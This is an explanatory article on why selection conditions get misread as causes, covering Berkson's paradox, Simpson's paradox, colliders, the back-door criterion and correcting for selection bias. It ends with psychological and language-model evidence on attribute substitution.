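# When language models read a selection condition as a cause

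## What a selection condition is and how it differs from a cause

A reader can take the sentence "If a patient takes the new drug, the chance of recovery is 80%" in three ways. It may describe a group, meaning that 80% of the patients who took the drug recovered. It may be evidence about one person, meaning that a doctor who learns that a patient is on the drug should put that patient's chance of recovery at 80%. Or it may predict the effect of giving the drug, meaning that someone who would otherwise have gone without it will have an 80% chance of recovery if given it. Counting recoveries among patients who took the drug supports the first two readings. The third can be false while the other two are true, for instance if doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with mild cases.

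On the first reading, the clause about the drug is a selection condition, meaning a clause or filter that fixes which cases count without explaining what made them as they are. "Among patients in hospital" and "of the firms that survived" are also selection conditions. A causal description, such as "salt melts the ice on the path", states what produces an outcome, and so what would change if somebody acted. Large language models receive both kinds of statement in requests for advice, often in similar words. A model confuses the two when it reads a selection condition, or a pattern that the condition created, as a causal description. Given figures on the firms that survived, a model might recommend whatever those firms have in common as a way to survive, though the firms that failed may have had it too. The model may be answering an easier question than the one the user asked, which psychologists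 call attribute substitution. How often this happens is uncertain, since no known study has changed only the clause and measured the effect on a model's advice.

### Seeing and doing

Statisticians have separate notation for the two readings. Conditional probability, P(Y|X), is how common Y is among the cases where X holds. Interventional probability, P(Y|do(X)), is how common Y would be if an outside act made X hold. A large share of houses with a fire engine at the door are on fire, so P(fire|engine) is high. Sending an engine to a house picked at random does not set it on fire, so P(fire|do(engine)) is no higher than the ordinary rate of house fires.

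The two numbers often differ because of a confounder, which is a shared cause that makes two things go together even if neither causes the other. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, give the example of people who carry matches. They get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because smoking causes lung cancer and also leads people to carry matches. Carrying matches therefore helps to predict lung cancer, but taking the matches away would not change the risk. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, make the same point with stained fingertips, which help to predict gum disease. They define a cause as something that changes an outcome when perturbed. Stained fingertips don't meet this definition, because scrubbing them would not affect gum disease.

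Part of what makes the slip so easy is that the condition itself looks identical on both sides. Sargsyan (2026), in *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models*, gave a computer-checked proof that "X = x" picks out the same event whether someone observes it or brings it about. The difference lies in the mechanisms underneath. In Sargsyan's example a common cause U occurs with probability p, and X and Y both simply copy it. Picture a house where the lamp and the fridge go dead exactly when the power fails. Anyone who sees the lamp dead can be certain that the fridge is dead too:

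P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1

Unplugging the lamp has no effect on the fridge, which is dead only as often as the power fails:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = p

Keeping only the cases in which X already has the value of interest is, as Sargsyan notes, selection and not intervention.

### A firm that hires on either of two strengths

No common cause is needed for a misleading pattern. The selection condition can make one by itself.

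Suppose a firm has 400 applicants. Each has a strong or weak interview and a strong or weak test, with 100 applicants in each of the four combinations, so an applicant's interview result doesn't help predict their test result. Neither skill affects the other. The firm hires anyone who is strong in at least one, so it hires 300 people and rejects the 100 who are weak in both.

| | Strong test | Weak test | Strong tests among applicants | Strong tests among those hired |
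|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong interview | 100, all hired | 100, all hired | 50% | 50% |
| Weak interview | 100, all hired | 100, all rejected | 50% | 100% |

An analyst who has only the staff files finds that half of the strong interviewees have strong test results, compared with all of the weak interviewees. The two skills have a correlation of −0.5 among staff, although they were uncorrelated among applicants. More data would not help, because the hiring rule, rather than chance, produces these percentages. They would be the same with 400,000 applicants in the same proportions.

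If the firm coached the 100 weak interviewees on its staff until they interviewed well, all 100 would still have strong test scores, so withholding the coaching would gain the firm nothing. The mistaken explanation that people who interview well neglect their studies is tempting because it sounds like ordinary knowledge about the world. It would lead the firm to cut interview coaching in order to protect technical ability.

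A second piece of bad advice is to recruit people who interview badly, on the grounds that they always test well. In the next pool of 400, only 100 of the 200 weak interviewees have strong tests. If a firm hired only those 200, 50% of its recruits would have strong tests, compared with 67% (200 of 300) under the old rule. All the weak interviewees it hired under that rule had strong tests only because it rejected those with weak tests.

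The pattern is still real. As long as the old rule was in force, a manager who hears that a new colleague interviewed badly can correctly infer that the colleague's test was strong. This inference uses P(strong test | weak interview, hired), which is 1. The coaching plan depends instead on P(strong test | do(weak interview)), which is one half for applicants.

Selection affects real scores in the same way, and it can reverse an existing correlation as well as create one. In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey took the mathematics and verbal scores of about 1,400 young Americans who had sat the SAT, a college entrance test, and found a correlation of 0.73. Among those who would get into an imagined university that requires a total of at least 1320, the correlation was −0.33. For a college whose students all score between 1200 and 1300, because weaker applicants fail to get in and stronger ones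 go elsewhere, it was −0.84.

### Common effects

Being hired is a collider, a common effect of two things, here the interview and the test. Looking only at cases where a collider has one value can make its causes appear related. For example, a car may fail to start because the battery is flat or because the tank is empty. Across all cars, these two faults are nearly unrelated, but among cars that won't start, a full tank suggests that the battery is flat.

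Conditioning on a variable means restricting the cases by it or adjusting for it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a confounder can bias a result if the analyst does not condition on it, whereas a collider can bias a result if the analyst does. Controlling for everything therefore doesn't protect against bias and may introduce it.

Selection bias is a misleading pattern caused by how cases entered the sample. A restaurant that surveys only its regulars, for example, will hear that the food is good. For causal questions, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins propose limiting the term to bias that comes from conditioning on a common effect. Selecting on a consequence of that effect can also produce the bias. In one of their examples, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and doctors give a diuretic to people diagnosed with it. Restricting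 a study to people on the diuretic creates an association between the gene variant and smoking, just as restricting it to heart patients would. Machine-learning researchers also use "selection bias" for a separate problem, a model's preference for certain answer options, such as always choosing A.

Many selection conditions do not change how two traits are related. "Among applicants born in May" selects people by birth month, which neither interviews nor tests affect, and in a large pool the two skills would be as unrelated in that group as among all applicants.

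### Pearl's three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The lowest level is association, which is what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, or what would happen if we did something. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of doubling a price. Sales data alone cannot settle what would happen, because customers may not react as they did to earlier rises. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern how a particular case would have gone otherwise, such as what Joe would earn had he finished college, given what he earns now and that he left after two years. Answering a question requires information from its own level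 or a higher one. Whether to cut the coaching is a question about intervention, but the firm's staff files only provide information about association, so the firm cannot answer it from the files without also knowing something about how people came to be in them.

Philosophers have disputed the line between the upper two levels, intervention and counterfactual. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and its own results also put that line in doubt. The objection does not affect the lower boundary, between association and intervention, which is the one overlooked when a selection condition is read as a cause. People who study language models are also prone to this mistake. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues,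 2026) warns that a pattern of activity inside a model may correlate with refusals to answer even though no one has shown that changing the pattern would change the refusals.

### Berkson's hospital patients

The hiring example resembles one about hospitals. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, showed that two diseases unrelated in the population can appear related among hospital patients, an effect now called Berkson's paradox or Berkson's bias. Berkson used diabetes and inflammation of the gall bladder, a pair that mattered in practice because, as Downey relates, some doctors of the time were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes.

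Downey's simplified version starts with a million people, of whom 1% have diabetes and 3% have the gall bladder disease, independently. Either disease alone gives a 5% chance of being in hospital, both together give 9.75%, and people with neither have a 1% chance. The expected number of diabetics in hospital is 514, of whom 29 have the gall bladder disease, or a little under 6%. Among the 11,088 other patients, 1,485 have it, or about 13%. In the whole population, 3% of both diabetics and non-diabetics have it.

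A short formula shows where the distortion comes from. The odds ratio measures how far two conditions go together: it is 1 when they are unrelated, above 1 when they tend to occur together and below 1 when they tend to occur apart. Write s for the chance that a person of a given type enters the sample. Then

odds ratio in the sample = odds ratio in the population × (s for both × s for neither) / (s for the first only × s for the second only).

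With Downey's figures, the last factor is (0.0975 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.05), or 0.39, so the diseases seem negatively associated. In the hiring example, people in the "neither" group have no chance of being selected, so the factor is zero.

The factor can also exceed 1, if having both conditions raises the chance of admission steeply enough. *Admission rate bias*, from Catalog of Bias, describes a case that the epidemiologist David Sackett found among real patients in 1979. Respiratory disease and disorders of movement were practically unrelated in the general population, with relative odds of 1.06. Among people who had recently been in hospital, the relative odds were 4.06. So we cannot correct for selection by assuming that it always shifts the relative odds in the same direction.

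### The opposite error

When selection depends on only one of the two conditions, the factor is exactly 1 and the sample gives the right odds ratio. Kraus (1954), in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic*, made this argument against what he saw as excessive suspicion of hospital studies, including the early ones on smoking and lung cancer. Gall bladder disease can itself bring a person to hospital, but Kraus reasoned that smoking does so only through the illnesses it causes, and that a smoker with lung cancer is as likely to be admitted as a non-smoker with lung cancer. In his worked case, 60% of the population smokes and smoking has no link with the disease. Smokers also make up 60% of both the lung cancer patients and the comparison patients in the hospital, so no false link appears.

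Selection can even hide a real cause. Kraus described a second population in which smokers get lung cancer at a rate of 133 per 100,000 and non-smokers at 50 per 100,000. If the comparison patients have illnesses that smoking also causes, smokers can make up 80% of the lung cancer patients and 80.8% of the comparison group, so the hospital's records don't show smokers' higher risk of lung cancer.

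Dismissing a sound causal claim as an effect of selection is an over-correction, and Berkson made it himself. He objected that studies following smokers and non-smokers over time might mislead because of how their participants were selected. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 with a test, described by Zwahlen (2009) in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*. If selection at the start were responsible, the death rates of the two groups should have converged over time, but the association grew stronger. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a confounder instead, a genetic disposition both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Both men were wrong about tobacco because they assumed that a possible bias must be the actual explanation. The concepts they used were sound, and Morabia and Abel (2002) observe in *The making of an epidemiological theory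 of bias and confounding* that epidemiologists went on to make confounding and selection bias core concepts of their field.

Two similar clauses from drug trials illustrate the distinction. Looking only "among patients who stayed to the end of the trial" can make a useless drug look protective, even when the researchers assigned it at random. Hernán and his co-authors explain that side effects drive out some treated patients and severe illness drives out others, so those who stay despite side effects tend to be less ill. Looking only "among patients who volunteered for the trial" cannot create a false effect of this kind if the researchers assigned the drug after people had agreed to join, because the drug had no part in who joined. Whether the drug would work as well for people who never volunteer is a separate question. A model that answers "that is only selection" to both clauses has not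 learned the distinction, and in the second case it would lead its user to dismiss good evidence.

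## How to work out which question is being asked

"Patients who stayed to the end" and "patients who volunteered" are worded alike, and a reader can tell which one distorts a drug's apparent effect only by asking how people came to be in each group. The six steps below ensure that this question is asked. Anyone can follow them on paper, and developers can prompt a language model to follow them. For example, someone might ask, "Among patients who came back for their follow-up visit, 60% of those on the drug had recovered, against 70% of those not on it. Should we stop prescribing it?"

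1. Mark every clause that limits the figures or the question. Here these are "among patients who came back for their follow-up visit" and "of those on the drug".
2. Decide whether each clause restricts the group, reports evidence or proposes an act, and ask the user if the wording leaves this open. Coming back restricts the group, and being on the drug is something the clinic observed. The act is in the last sentence: to stop prescribing.
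3. Write down the quantity wanted. The figures give P(recovery | drug, came back), but the decision depends on P(recovery | do(drug)) and P(recovery | do(no drug)).
4. Sketch the causes of being selected. Would taking the drug make a patient more likely to come back? Would recovering? Does anything else affect both attendance and recovery?
5. Decide whether the clause fixes a common cause of the act and the outcome, a common effect of them, or a step on the causal path from one to the other. It may be none of these, like a month of birth, and then it does no harm.
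6. Answer, and say what the answer does not license.

### What the user wants to know

The word "if" often leaves step 2 open. A manager who asks "If customers use our app, how likely are they to renew?" may want a forecast for the customers who already use it, or may be deciding whether to push the app on everyone else. Sales records can be enough for the forecast, but the decision needs more evidence, because keen customers may both install the app and renew. It is best to ask the manager which of the two is meant or, if that isn't possible, to give both answers and label them.

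Joshi and colleagues use the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. For a forecast about anyone in the population who has X, the estimand is P(Y|X). For a forecast about someone with X who was selected in the same way as the people in the data, it is P(Y|X, selected). For a decision, it is P(Y|do(X)).

A decision can also concern a group that exists before anyone acts. A doctor with a female patient wants P(recovery | do(drug), woman), so the condition "woman" belongs in the question. P(recovery | do(drug), came back) doesn't help the doctor decide what to prescribe, because the doctor doesn't yet know whether the patient will come back, and the prescription may affect whether she does.

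### One table, three causal stories

In Simpson's paradox, two things are linked in a whole population but are unrelated, or linked in the opposite direction, in every part of it. A link that exists in every part can also vanish in the whole. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a table of 80 patients, shown here with neutral names for the two groups.

| Patients who recovered | Drug | No drug |
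|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Group B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Suppose the same proportions came from a very large sample, so that chance plays no part. Patients on the drug do ten points better overall but ten points worse in each group. Someone who treated both comparisons as showing the drug's effect would give the drug to a patient whose group was unknown, but withhold it on learning the group, whichever it was.

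In Pearl's version, group A is men and group B is women. Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, and they also take it more often (30 of 40 men, compared with 10 of 40 women). Sex is therefore a common cause of treatment and recovery, and splitting by it is right. To find what would happen if everyone took the drug, or if nobody did, we average the rates for men and women according to their shares of the whole population, which are one half each:

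P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

So the drug does harm, provided that sex is the only common cause. The raw figure of 50% for patients on the drug uses the same two rates with different weights, three quarters for men and one quarter for women, because those are their shares among the people who took it. In general, with z standing for the values of the common cause,

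P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

and only the last factor differs. The raw 50% is still the right forecast for a patient who is on the drug and whose sex we don't know, since that patient is probably a man.

The same numbers could come from a different story. Researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. Group A is the patients who came back for a follow-up visit, and group B is those who didn't. The clinic sends reminders to patients on the drug because it wants to check them for side effects, and recovered patients find the journey easier. Of the patients on the drug, 18 of the 20 who recovered came back, as did 12 of the 20 who didn't recover. Of the other patients, 7 of the 16 who recovered came back, as did 3 of the 24 who didn't recover. Coming back is a common effect of the drug and of recovery, so splitting by it is wrong. The bottom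 row gives the drug's true effect, which is to raise recovery from 40% to 50%. The request at the start of this section included only the top row. A clinic that stopped prescribing on that basis would lose one recovery for every ten patients it would otherwise have treated.

In a third story, group A is the patients whose blood pressure was low a week after treatment began. The drug lowers blood pressure in most people, which helps them recover, but it is also slightly toxic. Blood pressure is now a step on the causal path from the drug to recovery, so splitting by it removes the benefit and leaves the toxicity. A doctor choosing whether to prescribe the drug should therefore use the bottom row. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reaches the same conclusion about blood pressure and contrasts it with kidney stones, where the split table is the right one to use because stone size affects both the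 treatment and the result. The split by blood pressure is still useful to a chemist who wants to make the drug less toxic, if nothing else affects both blood pressure and recovery.

A cause can affect an outcome through paths that work in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes birth control pills that promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Holding pregnancy fixed blocks the second path, so it doesn't give the pill's net effect on clotting.

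No statistical test of the table can decide between these stories, even with more patients, because each story can produce exactly the same figures. Edward Simpson, after whom the paradox is named, noticed in 1951 that the sensible reading was sometimes in the split tables and sometimes in the combined one. As Pearl points out, the third variable was a common cause in one of Simpson's two examples and a common effect in the other, but Simpson did not follow this up.

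Part of the puzzle is that a drug that harms both men and women surely can't help people in general. Pearl proved that an act that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, provided the act doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. A drug doesn't change anyone's sex, so the drug in the first story harms people overall, despite its apparent benefit. The theorem doesn't apply to the follow-up visits, because there the drug itself moves people from one group to the other.

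Complete reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which they appeared in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. But the same mixing can exaggerate or shrink an effect without reversing it, and then nothing in the figures looks odd.

### Deciding what to split by

For step 5, Pearl offers the back-door criterion. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, then looks for chains of arrows, pointing in any direction, that connect the act to the outcome. A chain that starts with an arrow into the act is a back door, and it can make the act and the outcome correlated even if the act has no effect. The analyst should hold fixed a set of variables that blocks every back door and contains no consequence of the act. Holding a common cause fixed blocks a chain that runs through it, but holding fixed a common effect, or one of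 its consequences, opens a chain that was blocked.

Holding something fixed can mislead even if it was settled before the act, so this rule can't be reduced to a check on timing. An example from Hernán and colleagues helps to show why. Suppose a study of smoking and heart disease includes only people who agreed to take part. People with a healthy lifestyle smoke less and are more willing to join. A family history of heart disease raises the risk of the disease and also makes people more willing to join. Neither smoking nor heart disease affects who joins, but joining is a common effect of lifestyle and family history. Restricting the study to volunteers therefore links those two, and through them links smoking to heart disease.

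Adding more variables does not settle the answer either. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades. Within every age group, smokers get lower grades, but when the analyst also adjusts for parents' income, they get higher grades again. Without a causal account of the setting, the analyst cannot know when to stop adjusting.

Early Covid-19 figures show how an unstated condition can change the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the case fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. That can happen only if a larger share of Italy's cases fell in the age groups where the disease killed most often. An official predicting deaths among a country's known cases would use the overall rate, while someone comparing how patients of the same age fared in the two countries would use the rates for each age group.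 Both kinds of rate also have an unstated selection condition, "among people whose infection was confirmed", so step 4 would have to cover who got tested in each country before anyone attributed a difference to medical care.

### When seeing and doing give the same number

Conditional and interventional probability agree when nothing that affects the outcome also affects who gets the treatment. Random assignment ensures this. If a coin decides who gets the drug, the share of men is the same among the treated as in the whole population, so P(z | X) equals P(z) and the two formulas above are the same. This holds even if the coin is biased, so a trial that gives the drug to 90% of its patients estimates the same two recovery rates as one that gives it to half.

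Without random assignment, the conditional and interventional probabilities can still agree within groups. If sex is the only common cause of taking the drug and recovering, then P(recovery | drug, man) equals P(recovery | do(drug), man). The analyst doesn't need to know every cause of recovery, only enough of them to block the back-door paths. An observational study can therefore sometimes support a causal claim, and "correlation is not causation" is a poor objection to one that has measured the common causes well. How well it has measured them is a matter of judgement, because the data cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded.

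Neither condition protects against selection that happens afterwards, as in the story of the follow-up visits.

### When selection can be undone

Sometimes all the available data have been through a filter, and the question is whether anyone can work back to the whole population. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that, given a diagram of the causes, P(Y|X) can be worked out from the selected data alone if and only if selection is independent of Y given X. This means that among people with the same X, those with one outcome must be as likely to enter the data as those with another. A clinic that keeps records on all its treated patients and on a quarter of the others, chosen without regard to how they fared, meets this condition, so its recovery rates are right for both groups.

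The paper's example of a failure is a study of a training programme in which people with higher incomes are more likely to report what they earn. Suppose half of the trainees end up with high earnings, and 60% of the high earners report their income but only 20% of the others do. Then 75% of the reports come from high earners. Suppose instead that 75% of trainees have high earnings and everyone is equally likely to report. The reports look exactly the same in both cases, so no method can recover the true share from them, however many people reply. The paper's proof has the same form.

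Outside information can help correct for selection. Suppose a clinic assigns a drug at random and then emails its patients to ask whether they have recovered. Half of the patients are under 60. Of these, 80% reply, compared with 20% of the older patients. Within each age group, neither the drug nor recovery affects who replies. The drug raises recovery from 50% to 70% in the younger group and from 20% to 30% in the older one. Among those who reply, recovery is 62% with the drug and 44% without it, a gain of 18 points. Because the clinic knows all its patients' ages, it can weight the two groups equally to match their shares of all patients. Recovery is then 50% with the drug and 35% without it, and the difference of 15 points is the correct gain for all patients.

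Bareinboim and colleagues state the general formula for this correction:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z, selected) × P(z)

Here z must block the back-door paths between X and Y and, together with X, account for any link between Y and selection. The analyst needs z for everyone in the sample and must know how common each value of z is in the population, but does not need to know how common X is there. If z includes effects of X, the formula holds only when they have no further link to Y once we know X and the rest of z. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper includes a case that fails them but is still recoverable another way. *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, a follow-up by Bareinboim and Tian, covers cases where selection and confounding occur together and the methods for each cannot simply be combined.

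Inverse probability weighting gives the same result by a different calculation. It weights each person in the sample by one divided by their chance of being selected, so people from under-represented groups also count for those who are missing. In the email example, each younger reply counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each older reply as 1/0.2 = 5. For every 100 patients given the drug, 28 younger and 3 older patients reply that they have recovered. The weighted total is 28 × 1.25 + 3 × 5 = 50, the true number of recoveries.

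The follow-up visits are a harder case because recovery itself affects who comes back. The right weights would turn the 18 recovered and 12 unrecovered patients on the drug into 20 and 20, and the 7 and 3 patients not on it into 16 and 24, which restores the recovery rates of 50% and 40%. The clinic can't find those weights without knowing how often recovered and unrecovered patients stay away. It might learn this by telephoning a random sample of the absentees. Bareinboim and his co-authors note that such information is often unavailable, as it would be for the people who did not report their incomes.

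Drop-outs from a trial can be an easier case. If the researchers recorded symptoms until each patient left, and if symptoms and treatment together explain who leaves, they can calculate the weights without knowing what happened to those patients afterwards.

Weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who had no chance of being selected. The firm that hired on either of two strengths never hired anyone who was weak in both, so its staff files contain nobody who could be given extra weight to represent such people.

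### Saying what the answer does not license

Joshi and her colleagues use a pattern that is useful for step 6 in their work on the inner workings of language models. They list what each kind of evidence supports alongside what it does not. For example, if changing a pattern of activity inside a model changes how often it refuses requests, that supports a causal claim about the prompts the researchers tested, but not about new kinds of attack.

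A reply to the request about follow-up visits could take the same form. It could say that among patients who come back, those on the drug are less likely to have recovered, but that this is no reason to stop prescribing it, because both the drug and recovery may affect who comes back. It should not claim that the drug works, because the user gave only the top row of the table, which is compatible with a drug that helps, harms or does nothing. The reply can usefully name the missing figures, the recovery rates for everyone who started on the drug and for everyone who did not, including those who stayed away.

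### Whether the special notation is needed

Step 3 uses the do-notation, and not everyone accepts that causal questions require it. Pearl has written that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator". The statistician Andrew Gelman finds it baffling that Pearl and his colleagues wrap statistical problems in a causal structure. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner argue in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) that ordinary probability is enough, as long as the analyst writes down a model of every situation the question concerns.

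Their main example is aspirin. People with worse headaches take more of it, and their headaches also last longer, so a higher dose can go with a longer headache even if aspirin helps. To find the effect of assigning a dose, they describe two situations side by side. In one, people choose their own dose based on how bad their headache is, and in the other, someone assigns the dose regardless of severity. They assume that two things are the same in both situations, namely how severe headaches are in the population and how severity and dose together determine how long a headache lasts. They can then calculate the effect using the ordinary rules of probability. In their model, the expected duration is proportional to the assigned dose raised to the power −c, where c is the strength of the drug. If c is 1, doubling the dose halves the expected duration, and if c is 0, the dose makes no difference.

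This method avoids the do-symbol but keeps the distinction it marks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree that conditioning on the dose in the survey data gives the wrong answer, that there is no universal way to get from the observed situation to the imagined one, and that the analyst has to decide what the act would change. An analyst who held fixed the body chemicals through which aspirin works, as though the dose did not affect them, would remove the effect in question. Like any other method, this one would give a wrong answer if the model left out a common cause, such as a fever. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the dispute mostly verbal, because Pearl's side often uses "statistical" to mean only patterns among the observed variables. They regard the do-notation as convenient shorthand and do not propose giving it up.

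Anyone following the six steps can therefore write "if the clinic assigned the drug regardless of how ill people were" in place of do(drug). The longer form is more useful when the action doesn't fully control the variable. Mlodozeniec and his co-authors give the example of a health department that recommends higher doses of aspirin. People would still take more for a bad headache than for a mild one, so the recommendation changes how they choose a dose without fixing it. An analyst who wrote do(dose) with a single value would be estimating the effect of a different policy, in which everybody takes the same amount.

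## Why a model swaps one question for the other

Step 3 of the procedure, writing down the quantity wanted, is easy to skip because a request with a selection condition usually includes the answer to a related question. Whether the clinic should stop prescribing depended on P(recovery | do(drug)), but its request gave only P(recovery | drug, came back), which is also a percentage about the same drug and the same recovery. Psychologists have long studied what people do in this situation, and researchers have since used their experiments to test language models.

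### Attribute substitution in people

*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) describes attribute substitution, in which someone sets out to judge one thing, the target attribute, but without noticing judges a related thing that comes to mind more readily, the heuristic attribute. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002) gives an example about couples who live far apart. Someone asked what share of them separate in their first year may answer according to how easily such break-ups come to mind.

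In this account, the swap goes unnoticed when the target is hard to work out, when something related to it comes to mind at once, and when the two are similar enough that the person's checking doesn't catch the swap. People often check carelessly. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. But when asked for the ball's price, 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students answered wrongly, and almost everyone reports being tempted to say 10 cents. A request like the clinic's seems to meet all three conditions. The effect of an act is hard to work out, the percentage is already in the request, and it looks like the right kind of answer.

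The best-known test of the idea used a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., whom the researchers described as orderly, fond of tidy systems and with little sympathy for other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, and the two groups' answers correlated at −0.65. A third group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. Their ranking followed resemblance almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.97. They knew that the sketch came from unreliable tests taken at school, so they should have relied mostly on the size of each field, which would have made their ranking correlate negatively with resemblance.

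Kahneman doubts that educated people think "probable" means "similar". In his view, they understand the question but don't notice that they have answered another one. When they do notice, they adjust the answer or drop it. He accepts that in some cases participants may have understood the question differently, since a question about who will probably win a basketball game can reasonably be heard as a question about which team is stronger.

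Some wordings make a selection condition easier to notice. Kahneman cites work by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, who gave people problems with the same formal structure in different settings. People reasoned statistically most often about games of chance and rarely about the psychology of individuals, and they did so more when the problem explicitly mentioned a sampling procedure. "Among firms that survived" mentions a sampling procedure, but this only helps readers who already recognise it as one.

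### Causal stories and missing cases

People also give more weight to information that fits a causal story. Amos Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1980 that people sometimes judge an effect to be more probable given its cause than the cause given its effect, even when the evidence supports both equally. For example, if a set of father-and-son pairs has as many tall fathers as tall sons, a tall father is as likely to have a tall son as a tall son is to have a tall father. But the first feels more likely because fathers influence their sons' heights and not the reverse.

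Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem has two versions that require the same calculation, but only the second uses a statistic that suggests a cause. In the first, a cab was in a hit-and-run accident at night. Of the city's cabs, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Blue. Of every 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of them Blue. The chance that the cab was Blue is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. The median answer was 80%, which matches the witness's accuracy and ignores the proportion of Blue cabs in the city. In the second version, the two companies are about the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, yet the median answer fell to 60%,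 presumably because a figure about accidents suggests that Green drivers are careless.

That difference may not be reliable. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, gave the two versions to 337 people recruited online and found a median answer of 75% for both. Sloman also asked each person which facts in the problem bore on which others. People who linked only the witness to the colour of the cab gave median answers close to 80%. Those who also linked the share of Blue cabs to it gave medians between 46% and 68%, depending on the version and question order. So a person's own picture of the causes predicted the answer better than the wording did. However, Sloman measured these pictures rather than assigning them, and notes that some people may have been reporting a general connection, not a causal one.

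The psychologists Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum tried a similar change on medical tests in 2007. In problems of this type, 80% of women with breast cancer might have a positive mammogram, along with 15% of women without it. If 1% of women have cancer, then out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 149 without it test positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 5% chance of having cancer, but people tend to guess far higher. In a causal version of the problem, the false alarms come from harmless cysts, which 30% of women have and which lead to a positive test in half of them. The rate of false alarms is still 15%, but people neglected the rarity of cancer less when they were given this cause.

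None of these experiments asked anyone to choose an act, so they are only indirect evidence about the confusion. They do suggest that a selection condition is awkward to handle because it isn't one of the causes of the outcome. A reader who wants a causal story can leave the condition out, as most people ignored the mix of cabs in the city, or can include it by treating it as a cause.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied what happens when people ignore the filter a sample has been through, as when a social network hides news that goes against its users' views. In a simpler case, someone rolls six dice and shows you only those that land on 4 or more. You see 4, 5, 5 and 6, which average 5. The two hidden dice must show 1, 2 or 3, so they average 2 each, and the best estimate for the average of all six is (20 + 4) / 6 = 4. In Enke's experiments, a substantial fraction of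 participants did the equivalent of answering 5, taking the average of what they saw as the average of everything. According to Enke's 2017 draft, the answers were often split. Some people corrected fully for the filter, and many gave exactly the figure that ignoring it would produce.

*Complexity, Mental Frames, and Neglect* (Enke, 2017) reports that these people calculated deliberately and confidently, but the complexity of the situation had narrowed what they took the problem to be. In Kahneman's account, by contrast, people accept a quick impression without checking it carefully. The difference matters for language models too, because developers often try to improve a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning. That might help with a hasty answer, but if the model starts from the wrong quantity, calculating carefully won't correct the error.

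### The same pattern in models

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test for attribute substitution in a language model. They used Codex, an OpenAI system that wrote computer code, and began with simple requests it always got right, such as writing a function that adds its inputs. They then asked for the same function under a misleading name, such as "product_plus_2" for a sum. Across 90 such prompts, accuracy fell from 100% to 4–5%. Depending on where the name appeared, 52–80% of the outputs did what the name suggested.

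In a second experiment, which bears more directly on conditions, Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex to delete the files that used *all* of several listed software packages. With one or two packages, Codex was right on 90% of prompts. With three or more, at least 80% of prompts produced code that would delete files it should have kept, usually because the code dropped part of the condition and checked for any one of the packages or only for the first.

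In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 new puzzles modelled on the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. They then counted how often each model gave the tempting wrong answer. The models they tested, like Codex, are now of historical interest.

| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
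|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

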